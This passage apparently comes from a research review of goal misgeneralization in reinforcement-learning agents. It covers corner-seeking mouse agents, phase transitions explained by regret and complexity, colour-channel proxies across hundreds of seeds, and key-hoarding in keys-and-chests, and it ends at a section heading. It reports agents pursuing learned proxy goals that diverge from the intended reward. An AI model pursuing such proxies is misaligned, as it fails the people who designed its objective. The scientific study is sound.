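*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces the same network's behaviour to its last convolutional layer, where many channels have a clear meaning such as "go up" or "go left". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the 5-by-5 region, but often lead to the upper right when it is elsewhere. This is close to the rule that earns full reward in training, although an agent that followed the rule exactly would never leave the path to the corner to reach cheese outside the region, as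 this one sometimes did.

### Networks trained with other region sizes

Mini and colleagues had one network for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks trained with sizes 1 and 2 didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares, while the other 13 sometimes did. This is probably because cheese in such a small region is almost at the corner, so an agent can do well in training without looking for it.

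All 13 networks were less likely to reach the cheese when it was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square had a less consistent effect. It lowered the chance of reaching the cheese in nine networks, had no effect in three and slightly raised it in one.

Because only one network was trained for each region size, a difference between two sizes could come from the region or from the seed. The agreement between the 13 separately trained networks is more informative. In every one, the corner still affected whether the agent went for the cheese, even with a region 15 squares wide. The number of seeds is unknown for both the original maze with a fixed corner and CoinRun.

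### Training that passes through the corner

In all these mazes, some rule that favoured the corner earned full reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents in an environment where no rule favouring the corner earns full reward.

The maze is an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls, a simplified version of an environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse starts in a random cell and moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted for delay.

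In the main example, the cheese is in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. (A caption in the paper gives the first figure as about a third, but the reported setting works out to 40%.) Only a policy that always moves closer to the cheese earns the maximum reward, so this environment does determine the goal.

The agents still learned to go to the corner first. Training passed through three phases, with long periods of little change and rapid transitions between them.

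In the first phase, the agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. It still reaches the corner, because moves into a wall only delay it. From a cell five rows below the corner and five columns to its right, the agent would need about 12.5 moves on average, while the shortest path takes 10. In the second phase, it takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if such a path exists. In the third phase, it goes straight to the cheese.

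The second phase is far from optimal. Across all possible positions, cheese in a random cell lies on a shortest path to the corner only 29% of the time. An agent in this phase therefore reaches the cheese in about 58% of episodes. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping training at around step 2,000 in their example would have produced an agent that didn't reliably seek the cheese.

An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal, at least for part of training, even when the intended goal earns clearly more reward. This failure would be easier to notice than the one in the original maze, because the agent also misses the cheese in many training episodes.

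### Regret and complexity

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents may learn a proxy because it is simpler than the intended goal. Elliott and colleagues offer a way to measure simplicity and a theory of when it should matter more than reward.

They measure a policy's performance by its regret, which is the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's own. If w stands for the network's weights and R(w) for the expected return, the regret is

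$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w).$$

An optimal policy has zero regret. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to work. Around weights where the regret is at a local minimum, the volume of nearby settings whose regret is higher by less than a small amount ε shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as ε approaches zero.

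Suppose a network has only two weights, and its regret is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with regret below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the regret is just $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so λ is 1/2. The second policy is simpler in the sense that it constrains only one weight.

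The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner. Instead of a single network, this learner has a probability distribution over all possible weights, and it shifts probability towards weights with low regret as it sees more episodes. Elliott and colleagues prove that after a large number of episodes, n, the probability near a local minimum depends mainly on a quantity called the free energy:

$$F_n \approx n\,G + \lambda \log n.$$

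The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The regret term grows in proportion to n, and the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore win early on despite its higher regret, but a better policy will eventually overtake it. The change comes at the number of episodes n* for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{better}} - \lambda_{\text{simpler}}}{G_{\text{simpler}} - G_{\text{better}}}.$$

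For example, let λ be 100 for going to the corner and 300 for going to the cheese. If the regret is 0.1 higher for going to the corner, the learner switches to the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the difference is only 0.01, it switches after about 250,000. With a perfect proxy the difference is zero, so the learner never switches.

This may explain why a slightly imperfect proxy can persist through a long training run. It also predicts that an agent's regret will fall in sudden steps and that λ will rise at each one.

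Both predictions held in the grid. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 agents and found averages of 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimates rose rapidly at the transitions, as the regret fell. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, with no such jumps, so the estimates weren't simply reflecting larger weights.

### How consistent the phases are

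The 25 agents differed only in their seeds, and 23 passed through all three phases. This is good evidence that the order is not an accident of one seed. But Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the highest share of runs with two transitions, so 23 out of 25 is not typical. Even for these settings, 2 exceptions in 25 runs are compatible with a true exception rate from about 1% to 26%.

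They also trained agents with 14 or 15 seeds in each of 12 settings, varying the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese from 40% to 70% and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99. Agents entered the first phase early in training in all 12 settings, but they didn't always enter the second. In two settings with a discount factor of 0.99, every agent went directly from the first phase to the third. In another setting, only some did. A few runs went through a different intermediate phase, in which the agent behaved optimally only when the cheese was on one side of it.

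The agents favoured the top left corner because the cheese appeared there most often. Elliott and colleagues note that if the cheese were always in a random cell, the agent would have no reason to prefer any corner. Going to the cheese earned more reward throughout, so the learning process, rather than the environment, must explain why agents learned to go to the corner before they learned to go to the cheese. Whether an agent spent time in the second phase depended on the settings and sometimes on the seed.

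### From the idealized learner to ordinary training

The proof applies to the Bayesian learner, but the agents in the experiments learned differently. Ordinary training starts from one set of random weights and changes them in small steps, so it can't compare distant regions of possible weights and move to the best one. Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of episodes the agent has seen, but say the precise relationship between the two kinds of learning is an open problem.

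The theorem's conditions hold automatically for optimal policies in a grid like this one. For a local minimum that isn't optimal, one has to check separately that the estimates of regret don't vary too much. Going to the corner isn't optimal in the mixed environment, so the prediction that it will come first depends on that condition.

Other explanations could account for the order of the phases. An agent that starts by moving at random may learn that "up" and "left" are good moves long before it can relate them to the position of the cheese. Small improvements to the weights would then produce an agent that goes to the corner first, even if the Bayesian trade-off played no part.

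The timing of the first transition gives some reason for caution about the theory. Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger share of randomly placed cheese should give an agent more incentive to leave the first phase. If only the difference in regret changed, the theory would therefore predict an earlier move to the second phase. In the formula they fitted to their runs, however, the move comes about 69 training steps later for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share.

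The theory is also hard to test in the case closest to the original maze, where the cheese is always in the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese both have zero regret there, so the prediction depends entirely on which is simpler. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ on such levels for agents they had trained with mixed cheese positions. The estimates often changed abruptly when an agent began to seek the cheese, but they varied much more within phases and between seeds than the estimates for the mixed environment.

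## A maze with a yellow line, retrained with hundreds of seeds

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the agents learned to favour a place or a direction over the object that earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues used another maze task to see what an agent would do when location did not predict the reward. They replaced the cheese with a yellow line, placed at random in each training maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead of the yellow line, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

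An earlier version of the experiment used other objects. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. The agent always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. A preference for gem shapes can't explain both results, because this agent chose a star over a gem.

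### What the yellow line left open

During training, the only object in the maze was always a yellow line, so an agent could earn the same reward by going to yellow objects, to lines, or to whatever object was there. Every training level was therefore non-distinguishing, and each goal was a perfect proxy for the others.

Koch and colleagues call this "observation ambiguity", because several visible features identify the goal and training doesn't favor any one of them. They contrast it with CoinRun and the cheese maze, where they think the agents learned to go to a location because that was a simple pattern of movement.

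What counts as a mistake is also less clear here than in CoinRun. The coin was still in CoinRun's test levels, so an agent that ran past it was plainly ignoring what had earned the reward. The test mazes here contain nothing that earned a reward in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that going to the yellow gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

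### Whether networks favour colour or shape

One might expect a network to rely on colour more than shape, because colour is in the pixels, while the network has to learn to recognize a shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, found this in image classifiers. They trained networks on simple pictures in which several features, including colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested them on pictures that combined, for example, the colour of one class with the shape of another. All three types of network relied mostly on colour, and ten runs with different initial weights gave similar results. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more weight settings rely on a simple cue than on a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that relies on a simple cue.

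Other networks favour shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They then tested whether each network matched an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. On average, the networks chose the same shape 62.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical, so measuring it would not have revealed this variation.

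The variation was modest, though. The test used 50 sets of pictures, so 4.9 points is only two or three sets, and all 15 networks favoured shape. These results don't contradict those of Scimeca and colleagues, who deliberately made the cues equally informative. Ritter and colleagues attribute the preference for shape partly to the way people label photographs. In their own mazes, Brown and Young found that shape generally outweighed colour for reinforcement learning agents.

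### Objects too small to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the original code and report that the preference for the yellow gem appeared in several training runs with different seeds. They also found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The mazes vary from 3 to 25 squares across, and in the largest ones each square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

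The agent may therefore have chosen the gem partly because the gem was visible more often. An agent with no preference between the two objects would go to whichever one it could see, and choose at random if it could see both or neither. If the line is visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, such an agent would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The baseline for the 89% result is then 65%, not 50%. The gap is still large for 102 trials, so the difference in visibility probably doesn't explain the whole result.

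The experiment also had smaller problems. The line and the gem were slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Some mazes had dead ends where the agent couldn't reach one object without crossing the other. The yellow line must also have been invisible in many training levels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned to search for it, for example by following the left-hand wall.

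### A smaller maze and 100 seeds

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 squares, so the agent's picture shows the shapes clearly, and it has no dead ends. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. In the tests, reaching either object ends the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents.

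The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels.

The researchers measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other along the way. To find out how often, they tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

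Skill was measured by average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while a randomly moving agent takes 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels might average 200 steps even if it needs only 4 in most levels, but this rarely happened.

When choosing between the yellow gem and the red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and kept their skill. Several were just as skilled but had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill.

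Most of the 100 agents behaved alike when the line was red, which helps to reconcile the result with the claim by Langosco and colleagues that behaviour was consistent across seeds. Changing the line to green revealed differences between the agents that the original test could not have shown.

### Detecting yellow through red or green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts with how the agent receives a picture. It gets three grids of numbers, called colour channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow combines red and green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears in the red and green channels but not the blue one.

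An agent can detect the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. It can take the same route and earn the same reward either way, so training doesn't determine which channel it will use.

A simplified model shows how this could produce the test results. Suppose an agent gives each object a score and goes to the object with the higher score. If R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1, the score of a line is

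$$s = aR + bG + cB.$$

A yellow line scores a + b. Suppose training makes this total equal to 1. It doesn't matter how the agent divides the total between a and b, because it never sees red without green in the object it is looking for. Suppose also that a gem scores only 70% as much as a line of the same colour, because its shape is unfamiliar. The yellow gem then scores 0.7 for every agent, but the scores of the other lines depend on the agent:

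| | Mostly red (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) | Both equally (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Mostly green (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the red line | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score of the green line | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score of the yellow gem | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red line or yellow gem? | red line | yellow gem | yellow gem |
| Green line or yellow gem? | yellow gem | yellow gem | green line |
| Red line or green line? | red line | no preference | green line |

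The agent that relies mostly on the green channel applies the same rule in both tests, although it seems to choose by colour when the line is red and by shape when the line is green. This matches Ramanauskas and Şimşek's hypothesis that agents using mainly the green channel prefer the green line to the yellow gem, while agents using mainly the red channel prefer the gem.

The real networks are much more complicated, but the model also shows that the channels can't be the whole explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel and ignored shape would have no reason to prefer the line.

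The channels also don't explain why the agents chose a green line so much more often than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, which are not evenly distributed among the three colours and can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more similar.

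The textures seem to have affected how many agents came to rely on each channel, even though they had nothing to do with the reward and both channels still showed the line. A feature of the environment can make one proxy more common across seeds without increasing the reward agents get from following it.

When the new agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Only the agents that preferred the red line lost some of their skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the colours of the walls or the mouse may explain this remaining difference.

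### What the channels leave unexplained

If the channel explanation is right, an agent's choice between the red and green lines should help predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green should choose the green line in the first test and the gem in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a linear regression across the 100 agents and found that the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

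They had expected a stronger relationship. Measurement error can't explain much of the gap, because with 1,000 test levels each preference has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Fitting a straight line may explain part of it. In the simplified model, an agent that uses both channels equally has no preference between the red and green lines but clearly prefers the gem to the red line. A straight line fits that pattern badly even if the channels fully explain the agent's preferences.

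At least one agent departs from the pattern for another reason. Agent-8894, named after its seed like the others, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the simplified model, the gem would have to score less than either line, so this agent would have to be much more sensitive to shape than the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also suggest that it may have learned to detect the shape, with a weaker preference for green.

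All this evidence comes from the agents' behaviour. Mini and colleagues tested their explanation of the cheese-maze agent by changing values inside its network, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't report a similar test of the channels. Their explanation predicts the broad pattern well, but they can't say exactly how any particular agent recognizes the line.

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in another simple underspecified environment. These agents also generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. The researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one goal over another, but they suggest that subtle features of the environment may influence the choice.

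### 512 agents trained on a white line

Several agents in these experiments behaved very differently from the rest. To look for more such outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White appears in all three color channels, so there are more ways to detect it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

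In one test, agents trained on a white line had to choose between a white gem and a yellow line. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly skilled, whereas agents trained on a yellow line had usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This may be because a yellow line still appears in two of the three colour channels that show a white line, while a red line appears in only one of the two that show a yellow line. Agent-439 might have preferred the gem because it relied almost entirely on the blue channel, where a yellow line is hardly detectable, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't say how it detected the white line.

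Other agents were unusual in different ways:

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly skilled in every test.
- Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both strongly preferred blue lines, but only Agent-1278 lost its skill when the choice was between red and green.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour (red, green or blue), and strongly preferred purple lines.
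- Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, although a white line was what it had learned to reach.

Some of these cases, such as Agent-2875's failure on red, green and blue lines, are losses of skill rather than goal misgeneralization. Agent-439 is more worrying because it was skilled and had a clear preference that the other 511 agents lacked.

With so many agents and tests, some extreme results are bound to appear by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one such result. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, so the cycle was almost certainly a statistical accident. Agent-439's strong preference over 1,000 levels can't be explained that way, but how often such agents occur is much less certain. If the true rate is one in 512 runs, a second batch of 512 would have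 more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers could exist among large AI models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication from fewer seeds. It compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two runs stood out. Both showed a warning sign during training, in the form of sudden jumps in training error. Even so, models of the same size often chose different answers to individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

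A speech-recognition experiment is closer to the case of Agent-439, because the usual test did not reveal the problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six models trained with different seeds had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those in training. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second.

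### Agents trained on a red line

If the choice between channels causes the failure, removing the choice should prevent it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. They say they cannot explain this and leave it for future research.

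In the simplified model, agents could split if b varied enough between seeds. Training on a red line makes a equal to 1 but barely constrains b, because only the walls and the mouse could appear in the green channel. The yellow line scores 1 + b and the red gem scores 0.7. If b is zero or positive, the agent goes to the yellow line. If b is below −0.3, the green in the yellow line lowers its score enough that the agent goes to the red gem.

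Some evidence suggests that green and blue did count against an object. Given a choice between a red line and a green or blue one, some agents trained on a red line chose red in more than 80% of levels. Even a full preference for red should produce a lower rate, so these agents seem to have steered around the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may perceive green and blue lines as walls. A simple test would be to check whether the agents that avoid green lines are the same ones that choose the red gem over the yellow line.

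By contrast, Agent-1983, also trained on a red line, skilfully pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one. Blue lines never appeared in its training, so it had never received a reward for reaching one.

Training on a red line therefore determined which channel the agent had to use to find the line, but left open how the agent should respond to colours it had never seen in an object, and whether it should look for lines or for anything red.

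### What the seed changed

Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the training levels, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare to a person's genes and environment. Their experiments can't show which of the two made an agent rely on red or green. To find out, one would have to vary the initial weights while keeping the levels fixed, and vice versa.

The initial weights seem the more likely cause. A trained agent needs only about four steps to finish a level, so each agent must have played a very large number of levels in its 10 million steps, and the overall mix would be nearly the same for every seed. The agents also split between red and green on black backgrounds, where the levels differed only in their walls and object positions. But the levels an agent sees early in training could still push it towards one channel, and later training would not reward it for switching.

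The maze is also very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that it may not be varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape. Pure colours are rare in real images, so few objects would disappear completely from a channel the way a red line disappears from the green channel here.

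Even in this maze, the agents learned more than how to detect the object. In tests where both objects were invisible, some agents still reached one in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have had some way of searching the maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know what it was. Grey backgrounds make a pure red or yellow line visible in all three channels, and when they were used, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared, as expected. But the 200 agents trained on grey backgrounds lost much more of their skill in the tests, which makes it harder to tell what goal they had learned.

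## Keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests task, the agent moved through a maze of keys and chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, and collecting a key earned nothing by itself. The agent therefore needed keys to earn rewards, whereas the places that agents learned to seek in CoinRun and the cheese mazes played no part in producing the reward. However, the agent kept collecting keys when it had no use for more.

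### From a proposal to an experiment

Koch and colleagues credit the idea to Matthew Barnett, who suggested it in 2019 as a simple way to produce an agent whose goal differed from its reward. Barnett's training mazes would have many chests and few keys. An agent could then do well by collecting as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. The test mazes would have many keys and few chests.

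Barnett compared keys to calories, and Koch and colleagues make the same comparison. A taste for high-calorie food helped our ancestors survive and reproduce when food was scarce. People still have that taste now that food is plentiful, and it often leads to obesity.

Koch and colleagues adapted the task from Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects keys to open the locks around a gem. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes reversed this ratio but kept the same reward.

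In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use at most half of the keys. The game displays the player's keys in the top right corner of the picture, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons while there were still chests to open.

### Why every key was worth taking

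In a maze with k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task in a simpler grid, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most of the training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. An agent can open three chests in either kind of level, but doing so takes every key in those training levels and only three of the ten keys in the test levels.

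When chests outnumber keys at the start, an agent can never hold more keys than there are chests left to open. It therefore has a reason to pick up every key, whether it wants keys for their own sake or only to open chests. Training left open what the agent should do with surplus keys. Moving the objects around would not resolve this ambiguity, because it comes from the relative numbers of keys and chests.

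PPO may have strengthened the preference for keys, because it reinforces moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. Early in training, when the agent often fails to find a key, picking one up should raise the critic's estimate, because the agent is then likely to open a chest. The actor would learn to repeat the move much as if the key itself had earned a reward. This is useful when rewards are delayed, but it could produce a habit of collecting keys regardless of how many chests are left. Researchers could test for this by comparing the critic's estimates just before and after the agent picks up a surplus key.

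Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have an advantage when it is achieved more often than the intended goal, and keys may also have had this advantage. Early in training, an agent will pick up some keys without reaching a chest. The advantage shrinks later, because an agent that uses every key opens as many chests as it collects keys.

### What it costs to collect keys first

"Collect keys" is an imperfect proxy because an agent with no other goal could stop after collecting the last key, losing training reward by leaving chests closed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore describe the proxy as a mixture, which could give a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. They never used this reward in training. An agent pursuing the mixture still opens chests eventually but may collect keys too early, so the researchers call most levels with 3 keys and 10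 chests only approximately non-distinguishing.

The loss comes from delay. If an agent opens m chests at steps $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and each is worth 1, its return is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,s_i-1}.$$

Both teams used a discount factor of 0.999, so each step of delay reduces the value of a chest by 0.1%.

Suppose an agent in a training level takes each key straight to a chest and opens chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. Its return is 2.89. Another agent collects all three keys first, then opens chests at steps 50, 57 and 65. It opens the last two quickly because many chests are nearby. Its return is 2.84, only 1.7% less.

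Collecting several keys before opening a chest can be the best plan. If a second key is two steps off the route to the first chest, fetching it delays that chest by four steps. If coming back for it later would take 20 extra steps, the agent reaches the second chest 16 steps sooner by making the early detour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to compare 21,600 sequences to find the best possible return in a test level, because there are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten keys, 6 ways to order the chests, and 5 ways to combine the two orders without reaching a chest before having a key for it.

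Chests are also common enough in training that an agent will open some by accident. About a quarter of the 13 by 13 grid is walls, so 10 chests fill about 8% of the open squares. A path through 20 randomly chosen open squares would cross at least one chest about 80% of the time, compared with about 38% if there were only 3 chests. Real paths aren't random, but the difference suggests why an agent could get by in training without looking very carefully for chests.

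Suppose an efficient agent opens the chests at steps 25, 50 and 75 in a test level with 10 keys and 3 chests. If each of the seven surplus keys takes 10 extra steps to collect, collecting them all would add 70 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, this would reduce the value of each delayed chest by about 7%, since 0.999^70 is about 0.93. The effect on the total depends on when the agent makes the detour and whether the episode has a time limit. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, episodes end after 128 steps.

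| Behaviour in the test level | Chests opened at steps | Return without a time limit | Return with a limit of 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detour | 25, 50, 75 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Detour before the last chest | 25, 50, 145 | 2.79 | 1.93 |
| Detour before the first chest | 95, 120, 145 | 2.66 | 1.80 |

The detour reduces the agent's return by 2% to 7% when there is no time limit. With the limit, the agent runs out of time before the last chest, and its return falls by about a third or more.

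Langosco and colleagues report that their agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Unopened chests could explain a large drop, but discounting alone would not. But even an agent with the right goal might earn less in the test mazes, because it has to travel further when chests are scarce. A fairer comparison would be with an agent trained in mazes with many keys.

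The kind of mistake penalized in training probably explains why the agent kept collecting keys better than the small size of the penalty does. In CoinRun, a loss of less than 1% of the reward was apparently enough to change what the agents learned, but they lost that reward by making the same mistake they would make in the test. In the key mazes, training penalizes an agent for collecting useful keys in an inefficient order, but never for collecting useless ones. An agent could learn the best order for every training maze, which would make its rule a perfect proxy in training, and still chase every surplus key in the test.

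### Which goal the agent learned

Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But the agent may instead be collecting all the keys and then opening the chests, or it may have a fixed habit of going to any key it can see.

The reported behaviour counts against the strictest versions of these descriptions. An agent whose only goal was to collect keys would have no reason to open a chest after collecting the last key, but this agent usually did. It had also often opened all but the last chest by then, which an agent that always collected every key first would not do. Neither point is conclusive, because an agent carrying a key opens any chest it walks into and may have opened some by accident.

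Three tests would distinguish between the descriptions more clearly. In each, the agent already holds a key. The table is based on the assumption that an agent with the visible-key habit goes to a chest when it sees no keys.

| Learned goal or habit | A chest is close and the only remaining key is far away | No keys remain and a chest is off to one side | The agent sees only nearby squares, which contain a chest but no key |
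|---|---|---|---|
| Collect keys only | goes to the key | ignores the chest | searches for keys |
| Collect all keys, then open chests | goes to the key | goes to the chest | searches for keys |
| Go to any visible key | goes to the key | goes to the chest | goes to the chest |
| Open chests (intended) | goes to the chest | goes to the chest | goes to the chest |

Researchers could run the first two tests on the original agent, but the last would require a new agent. The original agent had no memory and saw the whole maze, including every remaining key, so "collect all keys first" and "go to any visible key" were the same rule for it. The rules differ only for an agent that can remember or search for keys outside its view.

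The agent's attempts to reach the inventory icons suggest a habit based on appearance. Moving towards an icon can't increase the number of keys it holds, so an agent that was good at maximizing that number wouldn't do it. But an agent that mistook the icons for keys in the maze might do so under any of the three descriptions that favour keys. For example, if it collected all the keys first, it would never open a chest, because there would always seem to be more keys to collect.

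Keys were scarce and chests were common in training, so the agent would seldom have held several keys for long. This gave it less opportunity to learn the difference between keys in its inventory and keys in the maze. The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes the confusion less likely because it shows the inventory in a separate channel from the keys in the maze.

Chasing the icons is partly a loss of skill, since the agent fails even to collect keys. The detours for real keys are a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, because the agent does reach them.

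None of the tests would rule out that the agent still treats keys as a means rather than an end, but acts as though every key would open another chest, as was true throughout training. The distinction doesn't affect whether this is goal misgeneralization, which depends only on behaviour. But someone trying to correct the agent would need to know whether to change what it pursues or what it predicts about keys.

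### Comparing the same maze with and without useless keys

Counting collected keys can overstate how much an agent seeks them, because agents pick up any key they walk over. In a test level with 10 keys, a route through 50 different open squares would cross about four keys by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead measured the average number of keys agents were carrying. They reason that carrying more than three suggests too much emphasis on keys, since there are at most three chests to open. Agents that earned less in the test levels generally carried more keys, which suggests that they could still collect them.

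This second measurement is useful because the return alone can't show that an agent is collecting too many keys. In one control experiment, agents trained only in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests performed less well when keys were scarce. An unfamiliar mixture of objects can therefore reduce an agent's return whether keys are scarcer or more plentiful than in training.

A more direct test would compare the same maze with and without the surplus keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control with a language model that moved through a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its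 moves followed a shortest path to the goal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues also built a maze with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and in 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could be due to chance.

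This attraction must have a different cause from the one in the keys-and-chests task. Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model in mazes where keys were scarce, and their instructions explained what keys and doors were for, which may have made the key seem relevant. But the same comparison would work for the keys-and-chests agent. If it opened the chests sooner without the surplus keys, the difference would measure the time it spent on detours, without counting the keys it picked up along the way.

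### What is known about seeds

Koch and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour without mentioning seeds. Langosco and colleagues include this task when they report that behaviour was generally consistent across seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds or say which parts of the behaviour were consistent. Every agent may have collected surplus keys while only some chased the inventory icons, or every agent may have chased the icons occasionally.

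Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with several seeds and report averages. The averages support the finding that agents tend to collect too many keys, but they can hide differences between agents. For example, two agents that carry five keys each have the same average as a pair in which one carries nine and the other carries one.

Different seeds could also produce agents with different goals that behave alike in the usual test. Two agents might both carry many surplus keys, but once the keys were gone, one might ignore the chests while the other went straight to them. To find out whether training produces the same goal each time, researchers would need to give each agent tests that distinguish these goals and report the results for each seed.

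## Agents that follow a partner or gather shields

The training levels in CoinRun, the mazes and the keys-and-chests task all lacked some arrangement or mixture of objects. Shah and colleagues describe two navigation agents whose training lacked a different kind of variation. One trained beside a partner that was never wrong, and the other trained in episodes so short that monsters were nearly always present.

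### Following an expert from sphere to sphere

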